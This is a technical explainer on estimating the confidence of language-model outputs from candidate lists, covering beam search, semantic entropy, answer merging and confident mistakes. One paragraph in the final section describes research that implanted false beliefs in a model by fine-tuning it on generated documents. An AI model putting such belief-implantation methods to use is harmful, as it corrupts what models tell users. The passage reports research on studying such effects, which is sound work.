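If ten samples include three answers that each appear once, the estimated coverage is 0.7, leaving 0.3 for unseen answers. When many answers appear only once, further sampling would probably produce more new ones. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) combines such an estimate with a measure of how similar the answers are, and finds that the correction helps most with the smallest samples.

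### When a short list beats random samples

A candidate list that leaves out some of the probability can still be more useful than random samples, which are noisy and often repeat each other. Fadeeva and colleagues compared the two as ways of estimating the average dissimilarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the answer a model gave and every output it could produce. A second language model judged the dissimilarity of each pair.

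With M random samples, the estimate is a plain average. With M beam candidates, it is an average weighted by their shares. If the beam list has mass m, and the average dissimilarity is μ_in for outputs in the list and μ_out for the others, the true value is

m × μ_in + (1 − m) × μ_out

The beam estimate is simply μ_in, so its error is (1 − m) × |μ_in − μ_out|. The typical error of the random estimate is σ / √M, where σ is the standard deviation of the dissimilarity. Beam search is therefore more accurate whenever

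(1 − m) × |μ_in − μ_out| < σ / √M

Fadeeva and colleagues then derive a simpler rule that doesn't require σ or the two averages. Because |μ_in − μ_out| can't exceed 1 and σ can't exceed 1/2, they conclude that beam search is always more accurate when m > 1 − 1 / (2√M), a threshold of 0.842 for ten candidates.

The last step doesn't follow, because a guarantee needs the smallest possible σ, not the largest. Suppose ten beam candidates have a mass of 0.85, all agree with the answer, and every other output disagrees with it completely. The beam estimate's error is 0.15. The standard deviation is √(0.85 × 0.15), or 0.36, so ten random samples have a typical error of only 0.11. A valid guarantee uses the fact that σ² is at least m × (1 − m) × (μ_in − μ_out)². Substituting this gives

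m > M / (M + 1)

which is 0.909 for ten candidates.

When the small model Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions, 22.7% of the lists passed the published threshold of 0.842. For answers of up to three tokens, 30–40% passed. Fewer would pass the stricter threshold. But beam search can do better without meeting either threshold. If outputs inside and outside the list differ in average dissimilarity by only 0.3, and σ is 0.4, a mass of 0.58 is enough.

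Fadeeva and colleagues tested six models on six question-answering datasets, with ten candidates per question, and found that beam search helped far more often than the guarantee suggests. The table shows the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) of the dissimilarity score, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Random samples | Weighted beam candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.505 | 0.543 |
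| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.477 | 0.478 |
| Qwen 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.327 | 0.355 |

They also tried four related scores. Across all five scores and six models, beam search gave a higher average PRR in 29 of 30 comparisons and tied in the other. Many of the gains are within the reported margins of error, but gains this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance. Results varied more on single datasets. With the Gemma base model, for example, beam search made the dissimilarity score slightly worse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

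Beam search's advantage over random sampling shrank as answers got longer and was negligible from about seven tokens. Random samples of longer answers contain fewer repeats, so beam search gains less by avoiding them. The experiments capped answers at 20 tokens, so they don't show how well the method works on paragraphs or long solutions.

It is less clear that the weights themselves matter. On 500 trivia questions, giving all ten beam candidates equal weight raised the PRR for the Llama base model from 0.623 to 0.668, but on a dataset of conversational questions it lowered the PRR from 0.502 to 0.470. Some of the benefit evidently comes from having ten different answers. Fadeeva and colleagues also tried a working version of the "anything else" entry, in which a few beam candidates kept their original probabilities and random samples from outside the list shared the remaining probability.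 This sometimes did better than plain beam search, but only with the right mix of candidates and samples, which differed between models and datasets.

These results don't carry over directly to the top share. If two outputs count as similar only when they are identical, one minus the top share is the beam estimate of the top candidate's dissimilarity, and every output outside the list has a dissimilarity of 1. In the three-transcript example, the beam estimate is 0.13 and the true value is 0.70, an error of 0.56. Three random samples would have a typical error of about 0.27. Judging similarity by meaning makes the missing outputs less important, since many of them agree with the answer.

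### When the model's favourite output is a bad one

*Beyond Tokens* (2026) notes that beam search doesn't guarantee the most probable output. A search that finds more probable outputs wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because in translation those outputs can be much worse than the ones beam search finds.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable output for each of 2,169 sentences under an English-to-German translation model. Exact search is feasible because each extra token lowers the log-probability, so the program can abandon a partial translation as soon as its score falls below that of the best complete translation so far.

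| Search | Translation quality (BLEU) | Missed the most probable output | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was an empty string. Beam search gave good translations largely because it failed to find these empty strings. Even with 100 candidates, it missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences.

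An empty output can win because it needs only one token, the end-of-sequence token. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.0001 at the first step, the empty string scores higher than a good 30-token translation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7, since 0.7³⁰ is about 0.00002. If these were the only two candidates, the empty string would have a normalised score of about 0.82.

This is an extreme case of the length bias in summed scores, and the model was much better at comparing outputs of the same length. When Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to the length of the human translation, it scored 37.9 BLEU on the sentences they could process, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search. This supports normalising scores among candidates of similar length, since their relative scores can be sound even when the highest-scoring output overall is useless.

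Larger language models have had the same problem. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, ran an exact search on LLaMA-7B, an early open language model from Meta, and found that its most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The figures for two versions trained to follow instructions were 16% and 7.7%. When the base model's most probable response was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer.

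Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model could give its highest probability to a bad output. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. Each good translation has a probability of (1 − ε) / 20 and each bad output ε / 10, so the good ones are more probable as long as ε is below 1/3. A scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts. If there were still 10 bad outputs, each would be more probable than any good abstract once ε was above about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. With ε just above that, random sampling would almost never produce a bad output, but an exact search for the most probable output would always return one.

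In machine translation, for example, a wider beam search can favour copies of the source sentence over translations of it. Ott and colleagues found that in 1.1–2.0% of their training pairs, the "translation" was largely a copy of the original. The trained model gave the first word of a copy a low probability, but after about three copied words it gave the next one a probability close to 1. A narrow beam usually drops the copy at the first word, while a wider one keeps it long enough for its score to catch up with those of the other candidates. The share of outputs that were copies rose from 2.6% with a beam of one candidate to 3.5% with a beam of twenty.

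A copy of the source sentence can also dominate the candidate list. If the copy's first token has a probability of 0.01 and the other 29 have 0.99 each, its total probability is 0.0075. A proper translation with 30 tokens at 0.8 each has a total of only 0.0012, so if these are the only two candidates, the copy's share is 0.86. Averaging by length doesn't help because the outputs are equally long. Ott and colleagues largely fixed the problem by filtering the training data and discarding candidates that shared at least half their words with the source.

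Wide beams reduce quality in only some tasks. Stahlberg and colleagues found that translation quality peaked at a beam size of 4 and then fell sharply, while grammar correction quality levelled off at about 10 with no later decline. Beyond that size, beam search always found the grammar model's most probable output. Wider search is therefore safer when an input has few acceptable outputs, which is also when a few candidates hold most of the probability.

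### Why the best of many noisy scores is too high

A wrong candidate can also win by luck. If scores are noisy, noise has probably raised the highest one, and this error tends to grow with the number of candidates. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, for a search over reasoning steps where each candidate is a paragraph of reasoning instead of a token.

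They assume that each score is the candidate's true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. One of the n candidates is right, and its quality is higher than that of the n − 1 wrong ones by Δ. The expected number of wrong candidates whose noise exceeds a value t is roughly

(n − 1) × exp(−t² / 2σ²)

The largest noise among them should be near the value of t at which this number is 1. Solving for t gives

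bonus ≈ σ × √(2 log(n − 1))

The right candidate gets no such bonus on average because it is a single draw. With 16 candidates, the formula gives the best of the 15 wrong ones a bonus of 2.33σ. This is too high for such a small group, since the average maximum of 15 normal draws is about 1.74σ. The fuller formula in the paper gives 1.77σ.

Setting the bonus equal to the quality gap Δ gives the largest number of candidates at which the right one is still expected to come out ahead:

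n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

This is between 2 and 3 candidates if the gap equals the noise, and about 16 if the gap is 2.33 times the noise. A modest improvement in the scorer can therefore justify a much wider search.

Dalal and colleagues' assumptions don't imply their conclusion that a search beyond this limit should do worse than no search. As long as the right candidate's quality is higher, it is more likely to get the highest score than any single wrong one, so choosing the highest-scoring candidate is still better than choosing one at random. Wider search reduces accuracy only if the scorer systematically favours wrong steps, for example because they are repetitive and easy to predict.

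Their experiments used 5,975 questions from ten subjects to compare two scorers, the language model's own average log-probability per token and a separate model trained to judge whether each step was correct. With a beam width of k, each of the k partial solutions produced k continuations, so a width of 4 meant choosing among 16 candidates. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

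| Model | Own log-probability, width 1 | Own log-probability, width 4 | Trained scorer, width 1 | Trained scorer, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The trained scorer helped all three models, while log-probability helped none of them noticeably. The evidence that log-probability lowered accuracy is weaker. Llama's accuracy fell by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9, but the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 and 2.7 points. The experiments stopped at a width of 4, so they didn't reach the predicted limit for the trained scorer.

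On Mistral's biology questions, the two best scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44.3% of 2,770 selections. In one case, the search rejected the right path because its score was 0.009 lower. Dalal and colleagues suggest checking for such small gaps, which requires no labelled answers, before widening a search. However, these scores are averages per token. If both paths had 200 tokens, a gap of 0.009 would be a gap of 1.8 in summed log-probability, and the higher-scoring path's softmax share would be 0.86 instead of 0.50.

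Noise also inflates the top share. Suppose two transcripts are equally good and their scores have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The higher score leads by 1.13 on average, and a lead of that size gives a share of 0.76. With ten equally good candidates, the best score is 1.54 too high on average but leads the runner-up by only 0.54, because noise has usually raised the runner-up's score too. Comparing the top two scores therefore removes much of the error that would remain if the top score were used alone.

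### Why a threshold depends on the number of candidates

Adding seven transcripts to the earlier three-candidate list lowered its top share from 0.87 to 0.66. This drop varies between inputs because it depends on how much probability the extra candidates have compared with the first few.

The table compares the same clip with a second one, whose top three candidates have probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05 and whose other seven have 0.001 each.

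| Number of candidates | Top share, first clip | Top share, second clip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| All possible outputs | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A threshold of 0.75 accepts both clips with three candidates but only the second clip with ten. Lowering the threshold for the longer lists wouldn't fully correct this, because the first clip scores higher than the second with three candidates but lower with ten. An engineer who changes the beam width therefore has to choose a new threshold on labelled outputs and measure discrimination again.

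In translation, adding candidates to the list can greatly reduce the top candidate's share of the list's total probability. If the lists had the average total probabilities that Ott and colleagues measured, going from 5 to 200 candidates would cut that share by about a third, assuming the same translation stayed on top. The number of candidates matters less for short answers, where the first few often hold most of the probability. In the trivia experiments by Fadeeva and colleagues, the beam-based scores were already good with three to five candidates and improved little with more.

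Some decoders also return a different number of candidates for each input, for instance because they remove duplicates or drop unfinished outputs. If only one candidate is left, its share is 1 however improbable it is, so a system that accepts outputs by top share should handle single-candidate lists separately.

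## When a flat list hides agreement or several right answers

The top share is too high when the right answer is missing from the list. It can also be too low, as in the earlier translation example, where three of the four candidates meant the same thing and split the probability among them. An engineer can fix a flat list by merging candidates if they are different wordings of one answer, but merging doesn't help if they are different answers that are all acceptable.

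### Merging different wordings of one answer

Suppose a model returns these candidates for the capital of France, with made-up shares:

| Candidate | Share |
|---|---|
| Paris | 0.30 |
| It is Paris | 0.25 |
| Lyon | 0.25 |
| Paris, France | 0.20 |

The margin is 0.05, and the entropy is 1.38, almost the maximum of 1.39 for four candidates. Adding up the normalised scores of the three Paris answers gives Paris 0.75 and Lyon 0.25. This raises the margin to 0.50 and lowers the entropy to 0.56, although the model's probabilities haven't changed.

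Merging can also change which answer ranks first. If "Lyon" had a share of 0.35 and the three Paris answers had 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, Lyon would rank first in the original list but second after merging, because the Paris answers total 0.65.

Any temperature should come after merging equivalent answers. Suppose "Lyon" has a share of 0.70 and three wordings of "Paris" have 0.10 each. Applying a temperature of 5 before merging flattens the shares, so the Paris answers total 0.67. Merging first and then applying the same temperature keeps Lyon ahead with 0.54. Averaging scores by length acts like a temperature, so merging length-averaged shares favours answers with many wordings.

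A merged share can still be too high if the list is short. Beam search tends to return near-copies, so all ten candidates could be wordings of "Paris" even if the model gives Lyon a fair amount of probability.

### Wording in multiple-choice questions

Different wordings of the same answer also compete for probability when the candidates are a fixed set of options. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, use the example of what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", but a language model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which isn't an option. A wrong option such as "Puddle" can then score higher, even if baths of all kinds have more probability in total. In another example, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but ranks "Canada" above "U.S. of A.".

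Nobody can list every synonym, so Holtzman and colleagues divide each option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:".

score = P(option | question) / P(option | generic phrase)

Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0002 after the question and 0.000001 after the generic phrase, while "Puddle" has probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but "Whirlpool bath" has the higher new score, 200 compared with 10. These scores can help to choose an option, but they don't directly give a confidence because they aren't probabilities.

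With the largest GPT-3 model, the division raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on elementary science questions (OpenBookQA) and from 61.0% to 66.7% on commonsense questions. On another set of easy science questions, where many right answers were stock phrases, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%.

It isn't clear that competition between wordings explains the gains. To remove that competition, Holtzman and colleagues reversed some questions. The original format compares "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as endings for "The bar closed because". The reversed format puts each reason first and compares how probable it makes the ending "so the bar closed", so the model scores the same string for every option. They conclude that competition was the main cause of plain probability's poor results. But reversing the questions improved plain probability for only four of eight models, and the average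 gain over all eight was 0.7 points. The less natural phrasing may have hidden some of the benefit.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, show how to check whether wording could matter at all. If the top two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other strings. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of the second option, its total would reach only 0.45. In general, unlisted wordings can't change the winner if

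1 − m < p₁ − p₂

where m is the list mass and p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities before normalising. The same check works for a beam list whose wordings an engineer has already merged.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when the prompt contained lettered options and one worked example, nearly all the probability went to the options. With two examples, unlisted wordings could have changed at most 5% of predictions for models trained to follow instructions. Yet two of the six models were most accurate when the options had the least probability, and dividing by the generic probability usually made the two strongest models worse. These models are several years old, but the results suggest that competing wordings are a minor problem when the prompt contains the options.

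### Semantic entropy

For free-text answers, an engineer has to find the competing wordings among the model's own outputs. To compute semantic entropy, the engineer samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and calculates the entropy over the groups.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, typically sample ten answers to a question and group them by meaning. The first answer starts a group. Their program compares each later answer with the first member of every existing group, using a small language model that predicts whether one text implies another. The question is included with both answers, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" end up together. If each answer implies the other, the new answer joins the group. Otherwise it starts its own. The program then adds up the probabilities in each group and computes the entropy over the groups.

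The formula in the 2023 paper averages −log(share) over the groups with equal weight. In the Paris example this gives (0.29 + 1.39) / 2 = 0.84 instead of 0.56. The estimate is biased because a small group counts as much as a large one, although Kuhn and colleagues call it unbiased. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) weights each group by its share, which gives 0.56. It also describes a version for systems that don't reveal probabilities, which replaces each group's share with its fraction of the samples.

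Kuhn and colleagues tested the 30-billion-parameter OPT model on trivia questions. Entropy computed after merging answers with the same meaning got an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for length-averaged entropy without merging and 0.79 for just counting the groups of merged answers. The model gave an average of 1.9 distinct answers to questions it answered correctly and 3.9 to those it got wrong.

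They also tested the plain margin between the probabilities of the top two beam candidates. On conversational questions about a passage, its AUROC was 0.54, barely better than chance. When they read the answers, they found that the margin between two wordings of the same answer was often similar to the margin between two different answers. They suspect the margin also does badly because it ignores how large the probabilities are.

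Farquhar and colleagues found that merging helped more when the answers were full sentences, which can vary more in wording. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average AUROC was 0.790 with merging and 0.691 without.

A newer test found almost no benefit from merging samples with the same meaning. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 539 factual questions that each had one right answer. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) was 0.589 for semantic entropy and 0.587 for an entropy over unmerged samples. Averaging by length lowered the PRR of the unmerged entropy to 0.561. Farquhar and colleagues averaged by length throughout, which may account for some of the difference between the two studies. Merging also makes less difference if the answers are mostly names or dates.

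### Errors in the merging step

If the program leaves "Paris, France" in a group of its own, the share for Paris falls from 0.75 to 0.55. If it puts "Lyon" in the Paris group, the share rises to 1. The second error is more dangerous because it makes a doubtful answer look certain.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where answers were wrongly separated. A model was asked when a television company launched its digital service. It answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The program treated these as different answers and reported high uncertainty, though the difference probably wouldn't matter to the person asking.

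One answer can also imply another without being implied by it. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) points out that "in the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century", but the two-way check puts them in separate groups. If each has a share of 0.5 and the shares are accurate, "in the 1920s" has a 50% chance of being right, while "in the early 20th century" is certainly right. An answer's confidence should therefore include the share of every candidate that implies it, which isn't possible with a single set of groups.

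Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand for each of two datasets, and their program agreed with the labels about 93% and 95% of the time. Small errors can still be common. If ten answers all mean the same thing, and each of the nine comparisons with the first answer is independently right 93% of the time, the chance that all ten end up in one group is 0.93⁹, or 52%. But one misplaced answer does little harm, because the main group still has 90% of the samples.

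More recent programs often use a large language model to judge which answers belong together. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found this method about 94% accurate on short factual questions. Most of the errors came from separating long-winded refusals to answer that should have been grouped together.

The grouping can be much less accurate on unusual text. When Kuhn and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, the model produced many nonsensical answers, and grouping accuracy fell to 61% in a check of 100 cases.

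The result can also depend on the order of the answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that these methods assume two answers either have the same meaning or don't, and that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. A real judge may match A with B and B with C but not A with C. If A comes first, C starts a new group, but if B comes first, all three share one. With shares of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 for A, B and C, the largest group would have 0.5 if A came first and 0.7 if B did.

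In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026) replace the pairwise checks by representing each answer as a point in space (an embedding) and grouping answers that lie close together. They report only a limited loss of performance, and their groups are easier to inspect.

All these methods can miss meanings that never appear in the sample. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* found that entropies estimated from ten samples were too low compared with those from a hundred. Wrongly splitting one meaning into several raises the entropy, so the two errors can partly cancel. A correction for unseen meanings reduced the squared error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

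The researchers also estimated the total number of distinct meanings, which in its basic form is

estimated number of meanings = meanings seen / estimated coverage

where the coverage is the Good–Turing estimate from the previous section. If ten samples contain five meanings, three of them only once, the estimate is 5 / 0.7, or about 7. A refined version of this count detected wrong answers better overall than semantic entropy did.

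Long answers are harder to group by meaning because two of them rarely mean exactly the same thing. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between answer length and the number of groups for a small Llama model. If each of ten answers ends up in its own group, the version of semantic entropy that counts samples gives log 10, or 2.30, so it can't distinguish between such inputs.

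### Merging words and phrases instead of whole outputs

Long outputs that differ as a whole may still agree on most of their parts, so an output with a low share can be reliable in most places.

Farquhar and colleagues applied this idea to biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 people. They broke the text into 150 factual claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and they averaged the semantic entropy across each claim's questions. The averaged entropy detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

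In speech recognition, the parts are words, and *Hystoc* (Beneš, Kocour and Burget, 2024) turns the scores of whole transcripts into confidences for individual words. It starts with the highest-scoring transcript and aligns each of the others with it, using the fewest possible insertions, deletions and substitutions. This produces a row of slots, each holding the transcripts' words at that position, with a marker for "no word" where a transcript has none. A word's confidence is the sum of the softmax shares of the transcripts that have it in that slot.

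In the paper's example, the transcripts ABC, AB and AC have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. All three contain A, so its confidence is 1.0. B appears in ABC and AB, so its confidence is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. C appears in ABC and AC, so its confidence is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. Researchers in the 1990s added up shares similarly. Hystoc needs only a list of transcripts with scores, so it also works with neural recognisers that don't produce word graphs.

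Beneš and colleagues tested the method on Spanish television recordings with four recognisers and lists of 100 candidates. They sorted the recognised words by confidence, divided them into groups of 2,500, and compared each group's median confidence with the fraction of its words that were correct. For three of the recognisers, accuracy rose almost linearly with confidence.

Raising the list temperature from 1 to 3 brought confidence and accuracy even closer together, while a temperature of 10 gave no further improvement. In the ABC example, a temperature of 3 lowers B's confidence from 0.90 to 0.76 and C's from 0.80 to 0.70. A stays at 1.0 at any temperature because every candidate contains it.

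This limit probably explains why lists of ten candidates still gave reasonably reliable confidences while lists of three did not. The best recogniser had a word error rate of 17.3%, so a 20-word transcript would contain about three errors. In a list of three, the other two candidates may each differ from the top one by only a word or two, which leaves many wrong words with no alternative and a confidence of 1.0. In a list of ten, the other nine candidates can provide alternatives to many more words and so lower the confidence in them.

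The exception was a recurrent transducer, a type of recogniser whose confidences matched accuracy poorly. When the researchers pooled candidates from the two best recognisers, the word error rate was 17.0%, but adding the transducer raised it to 21.5%. They have no firm explanation for this.

Word confidences were more useful for voting. When the two best recognisers voted on each word with equal confidence, the error rate was 17.4%. Using Hystoc's confidences instead reduced it to 16.8%. However, the calibration test doesn't count words that the recogniser left out.

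The same addition works for sequence labelling, where a model marks spans of text such as names and dates. Here are three candidate labellings of "Ann Lee joined the Bank of England in May", with made-up shares:

| Labelled spans | Share |
|---|---|
| Ann Lee (person), Bank of England (organisation), May (date) | 0.40 |
| Ann Lee (person), Bank (organisation), England (place), May (date) | 0.35 |
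| Ann Lee (person), Bank of England (organisation) | 0.25 |

The top share is 0.40, but "Ann Lee" has a confidence of 1.0 as a person, "May" 0.75 as a date and "Bank of England" 0.65 as an organisation. Two spans should count as the same only if their labels and both boundaries match. Adding up labels word by word would give "Bank" a confidence of 1.0 as part of an organisation and hide the doubt about where the name ends. If a model's scores depend only on neighbouring labels, the forward–backward algorithm described earlier can compute these totals over all possible labellings, not just those on a short list.

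### Several different right answers

Merging can't help when the answers differ in meaning but are all acceptable. If a model names ten desert animals with a share of 0.1 each, the list is as flat as it can be, yet every answer is right.

Goloburda and colleagues tested this with questions that have several right answers. They reworded each one to ask for any single answer, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." They also rewrote each question so that only one answer was right, which gave the 539 questions mentioned earlier. The table shows the PRR for some of the 16 confidence scores they compared, averaged over the five models.

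| Score | One right answer | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 |
| Entropy without merging | 0.587 | 0.425 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.611 | 0.262 |

All 16 scores did worse on questions with several right answers. Semantic entropy worsened about as much as plain sequence probability, as expected if the flatness comes from real differences in meaning. Semantic density, which also combines probabilities with similarity of meaning, did best on questions with one right answer but did worse than sequence probability on questions with several. The model's stated confidence worsened the most as a score, even though it doesn't use a candidate list.

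A third version of each question left out information the model needed, so the right response was to ask for clarification. A flat list is a useful warning in that case. An engineer would therefore want to know whether a question is ambiguous or has many right answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that information about ambiguity helps predict errors from uncertainty, but its method needs training questions labelled for ambiguity.

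Goloburda and colleagues also cite evidence that the probability of the top answer falls as the number of valid answers grows, while the total probability of all valid answers stays about the same. A confidence score for tasks with several valid answers could therefore measure whether a group of leading candidates is clearly more probable than the rest.

### Ratio and tail thinness

Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, propose two scores of this kind. The first divides the top candidate's probability by that of the k-th candidate, with k chosen on separate labelled examples:

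ratio = p₁ / p_k

With a large k, several good candidates can have the top shares without lowering the score. A second measure, tail thinness, is the sum of squared shares, which is high when most candidates have very small shares.

The table compares two made-up lists of ten candidates with the same top share.

| Shares | Margin | Ratio with k = 10 | Tail thinness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of 0.30, seven of 0.014 | 0 | 21 | 0.27 |
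| One of 0.30, nine of 0.078 | 0.22 | 3.9 | 0.14 |

The margin is larger for the second list, but both new scores are higher for the first. If the first list's three leading candidates are all good translations and the shares are accurate, the top candidate has at least a 90% chance of being acceptable. If they are instead "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille", that chance is only 30%. The shares are the same in both cases, so a high value of either new score is reassuring only in tasks where the leading candidates are usually all acceptable.

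Flores and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, BART Base and Flan-T5 Base, on nine datasets and ran beam search with 100 candidates. They measured the rank correlation between each confidence score and the quality of the top candidate, judged by overlap with a reference. The comparison included seven earlier scores, such as average token probability and agreement between outputs from randomly altered versions of the model. The table shows the best of these seven for each dataset, which is a demanding standard because the best score varied between datasets.

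| Dataset | BART: best earlier score | BART: ratio | BART: tail | Flan-T5: best earlier score | Flan-T5: ratio | Flan-T5: tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino translation | 0.516 | 0.546 | 0.649 | 0.508 | 0.200 | 0.380 |
| German translation | 0.512 | 0.653 | 0.648 | 0.462 | 0.209 | 0.190 |
| Russian translation | 0.602 | 0.768 | 0.779 | 0.488 | 0.491 | 0.506 |
| HotpotQA questions | 0.242 | 0.249 | 0.255 | 0.367 | 0.360 | 0.451 |
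| SQuAD questions | 0.394 | 0.505 | 0.493 | 0.577 | 0.565 | 0.582 |
| Debate summaries | 0.489 | 0.496 | 0.518 | 0.253 | 0.293 | 0.354 |
| Reddit summaries | 0.618 | 0.596 | 0.601 | 0.577 | 0.304 | 0.300 |
| CNN news summaries | 0.295 | 0.103 | 0.100 | 0.380 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| XSum news summaries | 0.323 | 0.082 | 0.131 | 0.383 | 0.196 | 0.212 |

At least one of the new scores beat all the earlier ones on six of the nine datasets with BART and on four with Flan-T5. The difference was statistically significant in six of these ten cases. The gains were largest for translation with BART, but with Flan-T5 both new scores did much worse than the best earlier score on two of the three translation datasets. With either model, both also did worse than the best earlier score on three of the four summarisation datasets.

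These correlations are absolute values, so a figure of 0.30 could come from a confidence score that was higher for worse outputs. The paper also leaves unclear whether the softmax for tail thinness takes probabilities or their logarithms, which makes the tuned temperatures, between 0.001 and 1, hard to interpret.

Comparing each output with a single reference is also a poor way to test a score designed for tasks with several right answers. Flores and colleagues found a good news summary that got a low rating because its style differed from the reference, and a bad one that got a high rating although it repeated a sentence. Such errors may partly explain the weak results on summaries.

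The best k for BART was between 79 and 99 in translation. For both sets of questions it was 1, which presumably means the second-ranked candidate, counting from zero. This fits the idea that translations have more acceptable versions than factual answers. Flores and colleagues suggest that summaries may need a k above their limit of 100, which would make an already compute-heavy beam search even slower.

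They also tried list mass, the sum of the candidates' probabilities. On Reddit summaries with Flan-T5, list mass had a correlation of 0.575 with quality, compared with 0.300 for tail thinness. On SQuAD questions with the same model, the correlations were 0.006 for list mass and 0.582 for tail thinness.

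## Confident mistakes

A model can put most of its probability on a wrong candidate even when the search works well and the right answer is on the list. This can happen because the model has learned something false or because its input leaves out a fact that would change the answer.

### Why a false answer can look like a true one

Suppose a model's training text mentions the founding years of two small towns equally often. Nearly every source correctly gives 1852 for the first town, but most give 1871 for the second because they copied a misprint of the correct year, 1817. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, whether or not the text is right. If 98% of the sources agree on the year for each town, a well-trained model gives both 1852 and 1871 a probability of 0.98. If each town's candidate list also has one runner-up with a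 probability of 0.01, both top shares are 0.99. The margin, ratio and entropy are the same for both lists at every temperature, so no threshold on any of them can accept the true year and reject the false one.

A peak in the scores measures how strongly the model favours one candidate over the others, and the training text determines whether that is a sign of correctness. It usually is, because people who make mistakes independently tend to make different ones, so sources that agree tend to be right. But if agreeing sources are right 95% of the time on one subject and 60% on another, a top share of 0.99 is much better evidence on the first subject.

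Facts are connected, so a false claim may conflict with other things a model has learned. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They further trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each on a mix of 40,000 generated documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The generated documents, which included news articles and textbooks, all supported one false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained models usually applied their false claim in related tasks, and mostly kept to it when told that their training had included something false.

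Facts that conflicted with basic science were more fragile. A model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues compared answers rather than candidate shares, but an answer that stays the same under this much pressure probably has a high share too.

Good calibration on average doesn't rule out confident mistakes. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 outputs a confidence of 0.95, 50 should be wrong, with the same confidence as the 950 correct ones. The errors may also be concentrated in one kind of input, like the spoken account numbers in the earlier temperature example.

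### How similar right and wrong answers can look

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 784 factual questions. The model answered 235 correctly, declined to answer 147 and got 402 wrong. The mean natural log-probability per token was about −0.10 for correct answers and −0.15 for incorrect ones, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.86.

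The usefulness of such a difference depends on the spread within each group. If both groups were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the AUROC would be 0.76, but with a standard deviation of 0.10 it would be 0.64. Kazei found heavy overlap and concluded that the score was too weak to use as a predictor. The incorrect group seems to have included refusals, which the model worded with high confidence, so the comparison probably understates the score's usefulness somewhat. It also used the token probabilities of single outputs, and scores from a candidate list might have predicted correctness better or worse.

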